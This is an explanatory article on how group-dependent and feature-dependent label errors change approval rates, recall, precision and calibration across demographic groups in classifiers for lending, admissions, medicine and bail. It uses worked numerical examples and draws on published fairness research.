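# How label noise changes error rates and approval rates across demographic groups in classifiers that make decisions about people

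## Labels, error rates and approval rates

A classifier is a rule for sorting cases into classes, usually learned by a computer from past cases. Banks use classifiers to help decide who gets a loan, hospitals to pick out patients for extra care, and some courts to help decide whom to release from custody. Each past case has a label that records how it turned out, such as whether a borrower repaid. Label noise means errors in these labels. Errors that are equally likely for everyone are mostly a nuisance, but errors that are more common for one demographic group, or that run in a different direction for that group, can also change who gets approved. The usual fairness checks may miss this because they rely on the same labels.

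### From a probability to a decision

Most classifiers of this kind first estimate the probability that a person's label is positive, then mark the person positive if that probability is above a cut-off. A bank's classifier, for example, might use an applicant's income and credit history to estimate the probability that they will repay. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the cut-off that minimises errors is one half, as the textbook chapter *Classification* explains. A lender's mistakes differ in cost. In the chapter's example, a bad loan costs six times what a good loan earns, so lending to someone whose probability of repaying is p is profitable only if p is greater than 6(1 − p), which puts the cut-off at 6/7, or about 86%.

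Take one group of 1,000 applicants, of whom 600 would repay and 400 would not. Suppose the classifier approves 450 of the 600 and 50 of the 400. Statisticians call the table of the resulting counts a confusion matrix:

| | Marked positive (approved) | Marked negative (refused) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 450 | 150 | 600 |
| Would not repay | 50 | 350 | 400 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

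Five rates come straight out of it:

- The base rate is the share of the group whose true label is positive: 600/1,000, or 60%.
- Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of truly positive people whom the classifier marks positive: 450/600, or 75%.
- The false positive rate is the share of truly negative people whom the classifier marks positive: 50/400, or 12.5%.
- Precision is the share of people marked positive who truly are positive: 450/500, or 90%.
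- The approval rate is the share of the group that receives the favourable decision: 500/1,000, or 50%.

Recall and precision have the same numerator and are easy to mix up. An applicant who would repay cares about recall, which is her chance of getting the loan. The bank cares more about precision, the share of its loans that are repaid. The approval rate equals recall times the base rate, plus the false positive rate times the share of the group that would not repay (0.75 × 0.6 + 0.125 × 0.4 = 0.5).

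"Positive" is a technical term here and does not mean good. When the label is "will repay", a positive mark gets the person a loan. When the label is "will be rearrested", a positive mark keeps the person in custody, so the approval rate is the share of the group whom the classifier marks negative. Suppose somebody mistakenly recorded some of a group's positives as negatives. A classifier trained on those records will tend to give members of that group lower probabilities of being positive, so fewer of them will clear the cut-off. That means fewer loan approvals but more releases from custody. In medicine, a positive label means illness, but a positive mark may get the patient treated, so a hospital that under-records illness in a group will tend to under-treat that group.

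### True labels and observed labels

The table above requires knowing who would repay. Usually nobody knows this, and the bank cannot observe repayment by applicants it turned down. The true label is the fact the decision-maker cares about, such as whether a person would repay. The observed label is what the data record for that person, and it may be wrong. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) give several pairs of true and observed labels: creditworthiness and loan default, job performance and a supervisor's reviews, recidivism and re-arrest. They criticize research on decision-making with AI for routinely treating the observed label as "ground truth". A firm that tests its hiring model on supervisors' reviews measures how well the model predicts reviews, which may differ from how well it predicts job performance.

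With two possible labels, a record can be wrong in two directions. The downward flip rate, e+, is the share of truly positive people in a group whom the data list as negative. The upward flip rate, e-, is the share of truly negative people in the group whom the data list as positive. The plus and minus refer to the true label. If the bank's files list 120 of the 600 good borrowers above as defaulters and list the other 400 people correctly, then e+ is 20%, e- is zero, and the files show 480 people who repay instead of 600.

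Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2025), in *Bias-Aware Mislabeling Detection via Decoupled Confident Learning*, define label bias as a difference between groups in either flip rate, or in both. By this definition, data can be badly biased even when two groups have the same number of wrong labels, if all the errors in one group change positive labels to negative and all the errors in the other change negative labels to positive.

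Theorists have to assume what the flip rates depend on, and *Regretful Decisions under Label Noise* (Nagaraj, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sets out the four usual assumptions side by side.

Under uniform noise, every label has the same chance of being wrong. *Fault Lines* (Jackson, Groth and Harmouch, 2025) gives the example of a clerk who occasionally mistypes a loan record. The error is equally likely whether or not the customer repaid, and it does not depend on who the customer is.

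Under class-dependent noise, e+ and e- can differ, but each is the same for every group. For example, a file on food stamps might list recipients as non-recipients more often than the reverse, because only recipients have to keep recertifying.

Label noise is group-dependent when the chance that a label is flipped depends only on the person's true label and group. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (Wang, Liu and Levy, 2020) points out that women often get less accurate diagnoses of cancer and other illnesses than men do. If doctors miss a fixed share of cancers among women and a smaller fixed share among men, the noise in the cancer records is group-dependent.

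Under feature-dependent label noise, the chance of an error can also depend on a person's other features. For example, clinics may miss high blood pressure more often in an elderly patient from a poor neighbourhood than in a younger or richer one. If the groups under study are women and men, the chance of an error then varies within each group, and a single e+ for women is only an average.

Each of these assumptions includes the previous one as a special case, and each is more realistic but harder to work with. Much existing software for finding wrong labels assumes class-dependent noise, which, as Li and colleagues observe, rules out label bias. Wang and colleagues, like many who work on fairness, assume group-dependent noise. This is an improvement but still a simplification, because age, income and neighbourhood plausibly affect how well a clinic or a court keeps its records, even among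 people of the same sex or race.

Jackson and colleagues deliberately corrupted the labels in 15 datasets and trained 22 kinds of model on them. Random errors did little harm to many of the models. Flipping up to 40% of labels at random did only modest harm to one robust model built from decision trees. The harm was much greater when the flips fell on one subgroup and ran mostly in one direction. Just 7% of this biased noise lowered a neural network's AUC (the chance that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one) by 4.4% on average. Sometimes overall performance held up while differences between groups grew. On an unemployment dataset with 30% biased noise, for example, another network's gap in precision between groups grew by 700%.

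### Why the errors differ between groups

Li and colleagues name three sources, and they call for rather different repairs.

Sometimes the label is a person's judgement, and that judgement is biased. In December 1986 two senior lecturers at St George's Hospital Medical School in London reported that a computer program for screening applicants discriminated against women and people with non-European-sounding names, according to a *British Medical Journal* editorial in the AI Incident Database. The program had learned from the school's own past screening decisions, and it denied interviews to as many as 60 applicants, according to Eticas Foundation's *St. George’s Hospital Medical School racial and sexual discrimination*. St George's was not clearly an exception. *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups*, a study of 6,901 people who applied to British medical schools in 1990,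 found that applicants from ethnic minorities were 1.46 times less likely to be accepted, even after allowing for qualifications and some other predictors. A European surname predicted acceptance better than ethnic origin did, which is hard to explain by a hidden difference in ability. A classifier trained on those decisions would have the selectors' preferences as its labels.

Labels can also be biased when some groups are tested less often, because developers commonly label untested patients negative. *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* (Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues, 2024) compared Black and White emergency patients at two American teaching hospitals, matched by age, sex, complaint and urgency. At the Boston hospital, White patients had blood cultures in 10.3% of visits and Black patients in 9.5%, so serious infections in Black patients may be more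 likely to be recorded as "no infection". Tests for troponin, a sign of heart damage, were less common there for White patients (17.2%) than for Black patients (19.3%). These differences are small, and the study counted tests, not missed illnesses. Still, they suggest that one hospital's records could be biased against different groups for different diseases. Even if groups were tested equally, labels could be biased because some instruments are less accurate for some groups. Pulse oximeters overestimate blood oxygen in people with darker skin, and dangerously low oxygen goes undetected in Black patients at nearly three times the rate in White patients.

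The remaining source is the proxy label, a recorded quantity that stands in for the true label. Proxies cause trouble when they mean different things in different groups. Health spending does this when one group has less access to care, and arrests do it when police watch one neighbourhood more closely. In an extreme case cited by Wang and colleagues, some states have sent Black men to prison on drug charges at 20 to 50 times the rate of white men, although people of all races in the United States use and sell illegal drugs at similar rates. Even if those prison records were completely accurate, "imprisoned on a drug charge" would be a very poor label for "broke the drug laws".

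### Four fairness requirements

Researchers have proposed dozens of statistical tests for whether a classifier treats groups fairly. Four of them matter for label noise:

- Equal opportunity requires recall to be equal across groups.
- Equalized odds requires both recall and the false positive rate to be equal across groups.
- Demographic parity requires the classifier to mark groups positive at equal rates.
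- Equal calibration, also called group sufficiency, requires a given score to mean the same true probability in every group.

Hardt, Price and Srebro introduced equal opportunity and equalized odds in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) as alternatives to demographic parity. They objected that a lender can satisfy demographic parity by choosing borrowers carefully in one group and carelessly in another, as long as it approves the same percentage of each. They also pointed out that when base rates differ, demographic parity forbids even a perfect classifier, one that approves exactly the people who would repay. Equal opportunity permits that classifier because it requires only that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whichever group they belong to.

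Demographic parity and equal calibration cannot in general both hold when base rates differ. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) shows that if a score is calibrated, the scores in a group add up to the number of people in the positive class. A lender's calibrated scores would therefore average 0.6 in a group where 60% would repay and 0.4 in a group where 40% would. The two groups cannot have the same distribution of scores, so a single cut-off will normally approve them at different rates. The lender could equalise approval rates by using a separate cut-off for each group, but then two people with the same score, and the same chance of repaying, could get different decisions.

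Equalized odds has a similar problem. Suppose the classifier from the confusion matrix is also used on a second group of 1,000 people, of whom only 400 would repay. If its recall is still 75% and its false positive rate is still 12.5%, it satisfies equalized odds and approves 300 people who would repay and 75 who would not. But the second group's approval rate is 37.5%, compared with 50% in the first, and precision is 80% instead of 90%, so an approval is weaker evidence of creditworthiness in the second group.

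These calculations use true labels, but an auditor normally has only observed ones. She can still check demographic parity, because that requires only the decisions and each person's group. Wrong labels may have influenced those decisions, but they don't affect the accuracy of the count. They can distort measurements of the other three requirements. At the bank whose files list 120 good borrowers as defaulters, an auditor measuring recall would use 480 people instead of 600, and her result could be too high, too low or about right, depending on which 120 are missing.

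## How wrong labels move a group's recall, precision and approval rate

Wrong labels change the scores a classifier learns, and so change who gets approved. If an auditor then checks the classifier against the same records, the wrong labels also distort her results. Both effects follow from the two flip rates, e+ and e-, by fairly simple arithmetic, which is simplest when the noise is group-dependent, so that both rates are constant within each group.

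### What a classifier learns from wrong labels

Take 100 people in one group who look the same to the classifier, and let p be the share of them who are truly positive. The records correctly list a fraction 1 − e+ of these positives. They also list a fraction e- of the negatives as positive, by mistake. Altogether, the share of the 100 whom the records list as positive is

(1 − e+)p + e-(1 − p) = (1 − e+ − e-)p + e-

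A model that fits the records perfectly learns this number as the score instead of p. *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) derives the formula for a single population. If flip rates differ between groups, the formula holds for each group separately, provided the model can tell the groups apart. For example, if 65% of some borrowers would repay and e+ is 0.3, the files record 45.5% of them as repaying, and the model learns 45.5% as their score.

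The lender then compares the score with a cut-off, t. Solving for p, a person clears the cut-off only if

p > (t − e-) / (1 − e+ − e-)

The right-hand side is the effective cut-off, meaning the true probability that a member of this group must have to be approved. Downward flips raise it, and upward flips lower it unless the cut-off is already so high that nobody in the group can pass. Groups with different flip rates will therefore usually face different standards, even though the lender uses the same t for everybody.

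The formulas hold only if e+ and e- add up to less than 1. If they added up to exactly 1, everyone in the group would get the same score and the records would contain no information about p. If they added up to more, the model would rank people backwards. Records that bad are presumably rare, and theorists usually assume they don't occur.

### A group in ten bands

A hypothetical group of 1,000 loan applicants is split into ten bands of 100. In the lowest band, 5% would repay, in the next 15%, and so on up to 95%, so 500 applicants would repay and 500 would not. The lender approves anyone with a score above 0.5.

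| Flip rates | Effective cut-off | Approval rate | Recall | Precision | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 0.5 | 50% | 75% | 75% | 25% |
| e+ = 0.3, e- = 0 | 0.714 | 30% | 51% | 85% | 9% |
| e+ = 0, e- = 0.3 | 0.286 | 70% | 91% | 65% | 49% |

With correct labels, the lender approves the top five bands. These contain 55 + 65 + 75 + 85 + 95 = 375 people who would repay, so recall and precision are both 375/500.

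Now suppose the files list 30% of the good borrowers as defaulters. Every score falls from p to 0.7p. The bands at 0.55 and 0.65 now score 0.385 and 0.455, which puts them below the cut-off. As a result, 200 more people are refused loans, including 120 who would have repaid.

If the files instead list 30% of the borrowers who defaulted as having repaid, the bands with true repayment rates of 0.35 and 0.45 get scores of 0.545 and 0.615. The lender then approves 200 more people, of whom only 80 will repay.

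Recall and precision move in opposite directions because the errors move the effective cut-off without changing the order of people within the group. When the cut-off rises, people who had only just qualified are rejected. They are less likely to repay than the people still approved (60% against 85% in the example), so precision rises. But many of them would have repaid, so recall falls. When the cut-off drops, the newly approved people are less likely to repay than anyone already approved, so precision falls. Recall rises because some of them would repay.

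High precision in a group can therefore be a sign of mistreatment. In the example, 85% of borrowers from one group repay because the bank refused people whom it would have approved if they had belonged to the other group, where 75% repay. A bank that saw only these repayment rates might conclude that it had chosen well in the first group.

The results in this example change in jumps because people are grouped into bands. A downward flip rate of 9% would change nobody's decision, because the band at 0.55 would still just clear the cut-off, but at 10% that whole band would fall below it. In a real group the probabilities are spread more smoothly, so small flip rates have small effects.

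When a positive classification means custody, the same errors raise the release rate. Suppose the bands give people's chances of reoffending, and a court detains anyone with a score above 0.5. If 30% of reoffenders in the group are never caught, the court detains 300 people instead of 500, and the share released rises from 50% to 70%. The imprisonment figures cited by Wang and colleagues suggest that police catch a smaller share of white drug offenders than of Black ones. If so, a court using a model trained on drug arrests will tend to release some white defendants while detaining Black defendants with the same true risk.

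### High cut-offs

The formula keeps every score between e- and 1 − e+. If the cut-off is higher than 1 − e+, the classifier rejects everyone in the group, including people who are certain to repay.

This is a concern for lenders because their cut-offs are high. In the textbook example, where the cut-off is 6/7, a downward flip rate of 10% (a tenth of good borrowers labelled as bad) raises the effective cut-off from 0.857 to 0.952. The lender then approves nobody, whereas with correct labels it would have approved the top band of the ten.

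Liao and Naghizadeh (2022), in *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, found something similar with American credit scores. They took published repayment probabilities for Black and white borrowers as the truth, then multiplied those for Black borrowers by a number below one, which has the same effect as downward flips. They chose the most profitable rule for the biased data and applied it to the original data. Even when the bias was fairly low, the rule excluded all Black borrowers. The experiment shows that the effect doesn't depend on having ten bands, but it can't show how often this happens at real banks because the errors were artificial.

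The rule for white borrowers did not change. Liao and Naghizadeh prove that this holds whenever the lender sets each group's cut-off separately and no fairness constraint links the groups. They also prove that the errors reduce the lender's profit, because the lender turns away good customers. But if the affected group is small, the lost profit is too, and the lender may not think it worth paying to correct the records.

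### Errors that run equally in both directions

When e+ and e- are equal, the label errors don't change decisions made at a cut-off of 0.5. Equal flip rates pull every score towards 0.5 but leave it on the same side. More generally, Menon and colleagues show that a cut-off of (1 − e+ + e-)/2 on the noisy scores gives the same decisions as a cut-off of 0.5 on the true probabilities. When the flip rates are equal, this formula gives 0.5.

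At other cut-offs, the errors do not cancel. If both flip rates are 0.3, the score is 0.4p + 0.3, and the ten bands have scores between 0.32 and 0.68. With a cut-off of 0.7, the classifier approves nobody, though with correct labels it would have approved 300 people. With a cut-off of 0.3, it approves all 1,000 people instead of 700.

For any pair of flip rates, the errors change no decisions if the cut-off is p = e-/(e+ + e-), where the score equals p. People with a higher p get scores that are too low, and people with a lower p get scores that are too high. So a group with noisy records loses approvals if the cut-off is above this point and gains them if it is below. At a cut-off of 6/7, upward flips would have to be six times as common as downward flips to leave decisions unchanged. It is therefore a weak defence for a lender to say that the errors go both ways. If clerks misfiled 11%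 of good borrowers and 11% of bad ones, the top band would get a score of about 0.851, just under 6/7, and the whole group would be refused.

The same kind of noise would have the opposite effect in a medical programme that offers a cheap test to anyone with at least a 10% chance of illness. If both flip rates were 11%, even people with no chance of illness would score 0.11, so everyone would qualify.

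### A fixed number of places

Universities and hospital programmes often have a fixed number of places and give them to the highest-scoring applicants. The cut-off is then the lowest score that gets a place, so errors in one group's labels affect the other group too.

Suppose that groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants in the same ten bands, where p is now the chance of graduating. Group A's records are correct, and group B's have e+ = 0.3. The effective cut-off for B is therefore the actual cut-off divided by 0.7, or about 43% higher. If the university has 1,000 places to fill, the actual cut-off is about 0.42, and the effective cut-off for B is about 0.6. The university admits six bands from A and four from B, instead of five from each. Recall is 84% in A and 64% in B, and precision is 70% in A and 80% in B.

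Group B does better here than under a fixed cut-off of 0.5, which gave it only 300 places. But the 100 places it still loses go to members of A with a 45% chance of graduating, while the B applicants they displace have a 55% chance. The university has little reason to notice, because it admits 740 people who will graduate, only 10 fewer than with correct labels.

The fewer places there are, the worse group B does:

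| Places | Each group's places with correct labels | Group A's places | Group B's places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | 200 | 0 |
| 400 | 200 | 300 | 100 |
| 600 | 300 | 400 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 600 | 400 |
| 1,600 | 800 | 800 | 800 |

Downward flips lower a score of p by 0.3p, so the strongest applicants lose the most. When only the strongest applicants are approved, group B's best candidates rank below much weaker applicants from group A. The errors have little effect when most applicants are approved.

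Group B can also lose places because of errors in A's records, even if B's own records are perfect. Suppose B's labels are correct and A's have e- = 0.3, so that the files list 30% of A's dropouts as graduates. With 1,000 places, the university again admits 600 people from A and 400 from B, and they are the same people as before. But upward flips raise the weakest applicants' scores the most, so here B loses less when places are scarce. It would lose none if the university had 200 places to fill, and 100 if it had 1,600.

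If both groups have the same flip rates and the number of places is fixed, label noise doesn't change who is selected. The noisy score always rises with p, so everyone keeps their position in the list, and the university admits the same 1,000 people as it would have with correct labels. But a lender with a cut-off of 0.5 and e+ = 0.3 in both groups would approve 600 people instead of 1,000.

In practice nobody has enough data to fit the records perfectly, and noise makes the ranking harder to learn. Menon and colleagues trained a spam filter after flipping labels at random, 20% in one class and 40% in the other. Its AUC fell from 97.5% to 95.1%, a modest drop given how many labels were wrong. They found larger losses on smaller datasets, so a small group with bad records may have unreliable scores as well as a shifted cut-off.

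### What an auditor would measure

Now suppose an auditor checks the classifier but has only the observed labels. What she calls recall is the share of people recorded as positive whom the classifier marks positive. Let a be the share of these recorded positives who are truly negative. The classifier marks true positives at a rate equal to its recall, and true negatives at a rate equal to its false positive rate (FPR). Under group-dependent noise this is just as true of people with wrong records as of people with right ones, so

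measured recall = (1 − a) × recall + a × FPR

In the same way, let b be the share of recorded negatives who are truly positive. Then

measured FPR = b × recall + (1 − b) × FPR

Menon and colleagues give equivalent identities, which they credit to earlier work by Scott and others. The formula for precision is simpler. Among the people the classifier marks positive, label errors change the recorded share of positives in the same way they change a score, so measured precision is (1 − e+ − e-) × true precision + e-.

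In the running example with e+ = 0.3, the files list 350 people as positive, and all of them would repay, so a is zero and measured recall is correct at 51%. But 150 of the 650 people listed as negative would also repay, so b is 150/650, or about 23%. Measured FPR is 18.7%, while true FPR is 9%. The lender approved 255 people who would repay, but the files show only 178.5 of them repaying on average, so measured precision is 178.5/300, or 59.5%, while true precision is 85%.

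| Flip rates | Recall: true / measured | Precision: true / measured | FPR: true / measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 75% / 75% | 75% / 75% | 25% / 25% |
| e+ = 0.3, e- = 0 | 51% / 51% | 85% / 59.5% | 9% / 18.7% |
| e+ = 0, e- = 0.3 | 91% / 81.3% | 65% / 75.5% | 49% / 49% |

Liao and Naghizadeh find the same pattern for the error rates. When downward flips occur at a constant rate, the people still recorded as positive are representative of all true positives, so measured recall stays accurate. But the recorded negatives now include some true positives, which distorts measured FPR. Upward flips at a constant rate distort measured recall and leave measured FPR accurate.

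If the auditor compares the group in the second row with the group in the first, whose records are correct, she will rightly see from recall that the second group is worse off. But she will get the comparison of precision backwards. According to the records, 59.5% of loans to the second group are repaid, compared with 75% for the first, so she might well conclude that the bank has been too generous to the second group. In fact, 85% of the second group's loans are repaid, and the bank has been too strict. If she compares the third row with the first, she will find precision nearly equal and may see no problem, though the true figures are 65% for the third group and 75% for the first.

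#### The same errors with different base rates

Equal flip rates do not make measured error rates comparable, because a and b also depend on the base rate. Writing the base rate as π,

a = (1 − π)e- / [π(1 − e+) + (1 − π)e-]

b = πe+ / [πe+ + (1 − π)(1 − e-)]

The more actual positives a group has, the more of them can be wrongly recorded as negatives. The earlier classifier that satisfies equalized odds has a recall of 75% and a false positive rate (FPR) of 12.5% in two groups of 1,000, where 600 people would repay in one and 400 in the other. If the files list 20% of the good borrowers in each group as defaulters, 120 of the 520 recorded negatives in the first group are good borrowers, and the measured FPR is 26.9%. In the second group, 80 of the 680 recorded negatives are good borrowers, and the measured FPR is 19.9%. An auditor would find a gap of seven percentage points even though the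 classifier's true recall and FPR are the same in both groups, and so is the share of good borrowers mislabeled.

Wang and colleagues use a different formula, in which true recall is (1 − e+) × measured recall + e+ × measured FPR. This formula conveniently does not require the base rate, but it assumes that among people with the same observed label, the classifier approves truly positive and truly negative people at the same rate. They argue that a classifier trained on observed labels has no other information about the true ones. But it also uses each person's features, which do carry information about the true label. In the running example, among people recorded as negative, the lender approves 51% of those who are truly positive and 9% of those who are truly negative. The formula would give a recall of about 41%, while the true figure is 51%.

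#### Scores that look equally calibrated

The same objection applies to equal calibration. In the running example with e+ = 0.3, a score of 0.525 exactly matches the share of people recorded as repaying, but 75% of the people with that score would repay. In a group with correct records, 52.5% of the people with that score would repay.

*On Group Sufficiency Under Label Bias* (Zhang, Salaudeen and Ghassemi) proves a more general result for group-dependent noise. If the flip rates differ between groups, a score that is equally calibrated on the observed labels will normally be unequally calibrated on the true labels. If the flip rates are the same in every group, equal calibration carries over to the true labels even when the groups' base rates differ, whereas equal false positive rates may not.

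They also measured the effect by adding errors to one group's labels and training ordinary models on the result. On data about whether law students pass the bar exam, the errors raised the average difference between what a score meant for one racial group and what it meant for everyone from 1.8 percentage points to 10.8. On a standard dataset about income, with gender as the group, the increase was smaller, from 1.3 points to 2.9.

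### When errors depend on more than the group

The results above assume that flip rates are constant within a group. If the rates instead depend on a person's features, x, the score becomes (1 − e+(x))p + e-(x)(1 − p), as Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) show in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*. The group then has no single effective cut-off, and the ranking of people within it can change.

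Suppose that half the people in each of the ten bands previously borrowed from a careful firm that misfiles 10% of good borrowers, and the other half from a careless firm that misfiles 50%. The average downward flip rate is still 30%, but the model's inputs now include which firm each person used. Customers of the careful firm get a score of 0.9p, so those in the top four bands pass. Customers of the careless firm get 0.5p, so none of them pass. A careless-firm customer with a 95% chance of repaying now ranks below a careful-firm customer with a 65% chance.

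The lender approves 200 people, of whom 160 would repay. Recall is 32% and precision is 80%. With a constant flip rate of 30%, recall was 51% and precision was 85%, so spreading the same number of errors unevenly lowers both. The trade-off between recall and precision depended on the errors leaving people's ranking unchanged.

The auditor also overestimates recall. The files list 350 people as good borrowers, and the lender approved 144 of them, so she measures a recall of 41% when the true figure is 32%. The good borrowers missing from her data are mostly customers of the careless firm, whom the lender refuses.

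In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) work out when this happens if all the errors are downward. Hidden positives are people who are actually positive but recorded as negative. If the classifier marks hidden positives as positive less often than recorded positives, measured recall is too high. If it marks them as positive more often than recorded negatives overall, measured FPR is too high. Both conditions hold in the example, where the lender approves 16 of the 150 hidden good borrowers, or about 11%, which is below the measured recall of 41% and above the measured FPR of 8.6%. Measured precision is either too low or exactly right, however the errors are spread, because downward errors never record a bad borrower as good.

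Fogliato and colleagues apply this to COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. The observed label is rearrest. For white defendants, measured recall is 52% and the measured FPR is 23%. If COMPAS rates fewer than 52% of the white reoffenders who escape arrest as high-risk, its true recall for white defendants is lower than the measured figure. Fogliato and colleagues think this is more likely than the alternative. That seems plausible, since people who avoid arrest once may have avoided it before and so have shorter records. But the arrest data can't confirm it, because they don't show who the hidden reoffenders are.

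Some patterns of feature-dependent noise are less harmful. If each person's label is equally likely to be flipped in either direction, a cut-off of 0.5 still gives the right decisions, even if some people's labels are much noisier than others'. Menon and colleagues prove this and show that, at any other cut-off, the right threshold for the noisy score differs from person to person. In one test, they mislabelled images of handwritten 6s and 7s, concentrating the errors on the images that were hardest to tell apart. With 16% of the training labels wrong, a simple linear model still classified 98.7% of test images correctly, measured against correct labels.

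They also give conditions under which the ranking stays the same at every level. Roughly, errors must be most common in borderline cases, and downward flips must not become more common relative to upward ones as p rises. These conditions are reasonable for people labelling blurry digits, because the hard cases are the borderline ones, but less reasonable for records about people. A clinic may miss heart disease in women even when the symptoms are plain, and a borrower with an excellent chance of repaying can still have an account at a firm that loses its paperwork.

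## When the damage stays in one group and when it spreads

Most calculations so far assume that the model can tell the groups apart, so that errors in one group's records change only that group's scores. But decision-makers often leave sex and race out of the inputs, sometimes for legal reasons. The model then gives the same score to everyone with the same inputs. Which groups the errors harm depends on how much those inputs reveal about a person's group.

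### A weighted average of the groups

Suppose 100 applicants have identical inputs, and 80 of them belong to group B and 20 to group A. A model that fits the records learns the share of all 100 whom the files list as positive, which is 0.8 times the share in B plus 0.2 times the share in A. More generally,

score = P(A given the inputs) × A's score + P(B given the inputs) × B's score

where a group's score is what the model would have learned from that group's records alone. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, derive this from the law of total probability. The weights depend on group separability, meaning how accurately a person's group can be predicted from the classifier's inputs. Researchers usually measure it by training another model to predict the group and reporting its AUC, which is 0.5 for guesswork and 1 for perfect prediction.

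If everyone's group can be determined from the inputs, one weight is 1 and the other is 0, so leaving out the group field makes no difference. If the inputs contain no information about group, the weights are the groups' shares of the population and are the same for everyone.

Suppose two groups of 1,000 loan applicants are each divided into the usual ten bands, and the cut-off for approval is 0.5. Group A's labels are correct, and group B's have e+ = 0.3. If w is the probability that someone with given inputs belongs to B, the score is (1 − 0.3w)p. In a case between the extremes, 80% of B and 20% of A live in the east of the city, everyone else lives in the west, and address is the only clue to a person's group.

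| What the inputs reveal | AUC for group | Approval rate: A / B | Recall: A / B | Precision: A / B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the group | 0.5 | 40% / 40% | 64% / 64% | 80% / 80% |
| East or west | 0.8 | 46% / 34% | 70% / 56% | 76% / 82% |
| The group itself | 1 | 50% / 30% | 75% / 51% | 75% / 85% |

The lender makes 800 loans in all three cases, compared with 1,000 if the labels were correct. Separability mostly changes how the 200 lost loans are divided between the groups. When the inputs identify the group, B loses all 200. When the inputs carry no information about the group, everyone's score is 0.85p, so the band at 0.55 falls below the cut-off in both groups and each loses 100.

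In the east–west case, the lender approves 30% of people in the east and 50% in the west, regardless of group. Errors in other people's files therefore harm the 200 members of A who live in the east, because they live where members of B typically live. The 200 members of B in the west are not harmed.

Low separability also makes the harm harder to detect. In the top row of the table, the classifier satisfies demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds, yet a good borrower's chance of a loan has dropped from 75% to 64% in both groups. An auditor would still get the wrong precision from the files, which would show 56% of B's loans as repaid and 80% of A's.

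If the number of places is fixed, low separability can eliminate the harm. Suppose a university has 1,000 places for the same 2,000 people, and p is now the chance of graduating. If the inputs contain no information about group, everyone's score falls by the same 15% and the ranking stays the same. The university then admits 500 people from each group, the same people it would admit with correct labels. With the east–west clue, it admits 560 from A and 440 from B. With full separability, it admits 600 from A and 400 from B.

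Whether the damage spreads also depends on group size. Suppose the lender's inputs don't show which group an applicant belongs to. If B makes up less than about 30% of applicants, the blended scores are close enough to the true ones that no decisions change. But if B makes up 90%, the lender refuses everyone below the band at 0.75, and members of A do as badly as if their own files were full of errors.

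### Medical images

Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023) ran the first experiments on this in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, which tested diagnosis on five datasets of skin photographs, retinal photographs and chest X-rays. They grouped patients by whichever of sex, age, race and skin tone each dataset recorded, giving eleven pairs of dataset and attribute. Separability, measured as the AUC for predicting a patient's group from the image, ranged from 0.642 for sex in retinal photographs to 0.986 for sex in chest X-rays.

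For each pair, Jones and colleagues relabelled a random 25% of one group's positives as negative. They trained ten classifiers on the altered labels and ten on the originals, and tested all of them against the original labels. In the five pairs with separability below 0.9, neither group had a statistically significant drop in accuracy. Above 0.9, the mislabelled group lost more accuracy as separability rose, and the other group was mostly unharmed. In one X-ray dataset, though, mislabelling women's images also significantly reduced accuracy for men. The researchers suspect that the network learned a separate rule for each sex and so had fewer images to learn the men's rule from.

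This fits the theory, but the evidence below 0.9 is weaker than it looks. All five of those pairs come from skin or retinal photographs, and all six above 0.9 come from chest X-rays, which differ in other ways. The experiment could also easily have missed serious harm in the skin data. In one skin dataset, only 11.6% of women's images are positive, so a classifier that missed an extra quarter of them would lose about three percentage points of accuracy among women, which is hard to detect in a test set of only about 1,000 images. In one X-ray dataset, 91% of women's images are positive, so the same failure would lower accuracy by 23 points, and the test set has about 38,000 images.

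Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, avoid this problem by using the same images throughout. Their classifier sorts mammograms into dense and non-dense breast tissue. They first grouped the images by scanner manufacturer, which a network could identify perfectly (an AUC of 1.00). For comparison, they also split the images into three random groups, which the network could identify no better than chance (0.50). In one group at a time, they relabelled 30% of the patients in the lower of the two dense categories as non-dense.

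They also varied the labels used to set the cut-off. They always set it to mark 10% of negatives as positive in a validation set (images held back from training), but the validation labels were correct in some runs and had the same errors as the training labels in others.

| Mislabelled group | Its recall before mislabelling | Cut-off set on correct labels | Cut-off set on biased labels | Other two groups, cut-off set on biased labels |
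|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random third of images | 91.6% | 91.0% | 82.6% | 82.8% and 82.6% |
| Fujifilm (2.7% of images) | 92.3% | 75.0% | 72.8% | 90.4% and 91.0% |
| Hologic (89% of images) | 91.5% | 89.8% | 51.8% | 84.4% and 82.8% |

When the mislabelled group was a random third, the damage was spread evenly, and it almost disappeared if the cut-off was set using correct labels. This is probably because everyone's scores fall together and the cut-off falls with them, which is also why a fixed number of places protects a group that can't be identified. Biased validation labels keep the cut-off from falling. Some people labelled negative are really positives with high scores, so they look like false positives, and the cut-off has to rise to keep the false positive total at 10%.

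When Fujifilm's images were mislabelled, almost all the harm stayed in that group, and a clean validation set did little to help. The cut-off depended mostly on Hologic's images because there were so many more of them.

When groups are perfectly separable, label errors in one group distort only that group's scores, but a shared cut-off can still spread the harm to other groups, as the Hologic results show. With correct validation labels, the cut-off dropped to suit Hologic scanners, and their recall mostly recovered. The new cut-off was too low for GE scanners, whose false positive rate rose from 17.0% to 22.8%. With biased validation labels, recall collapsed for Hologic and fell by eight or nine points for each of the other two makers.

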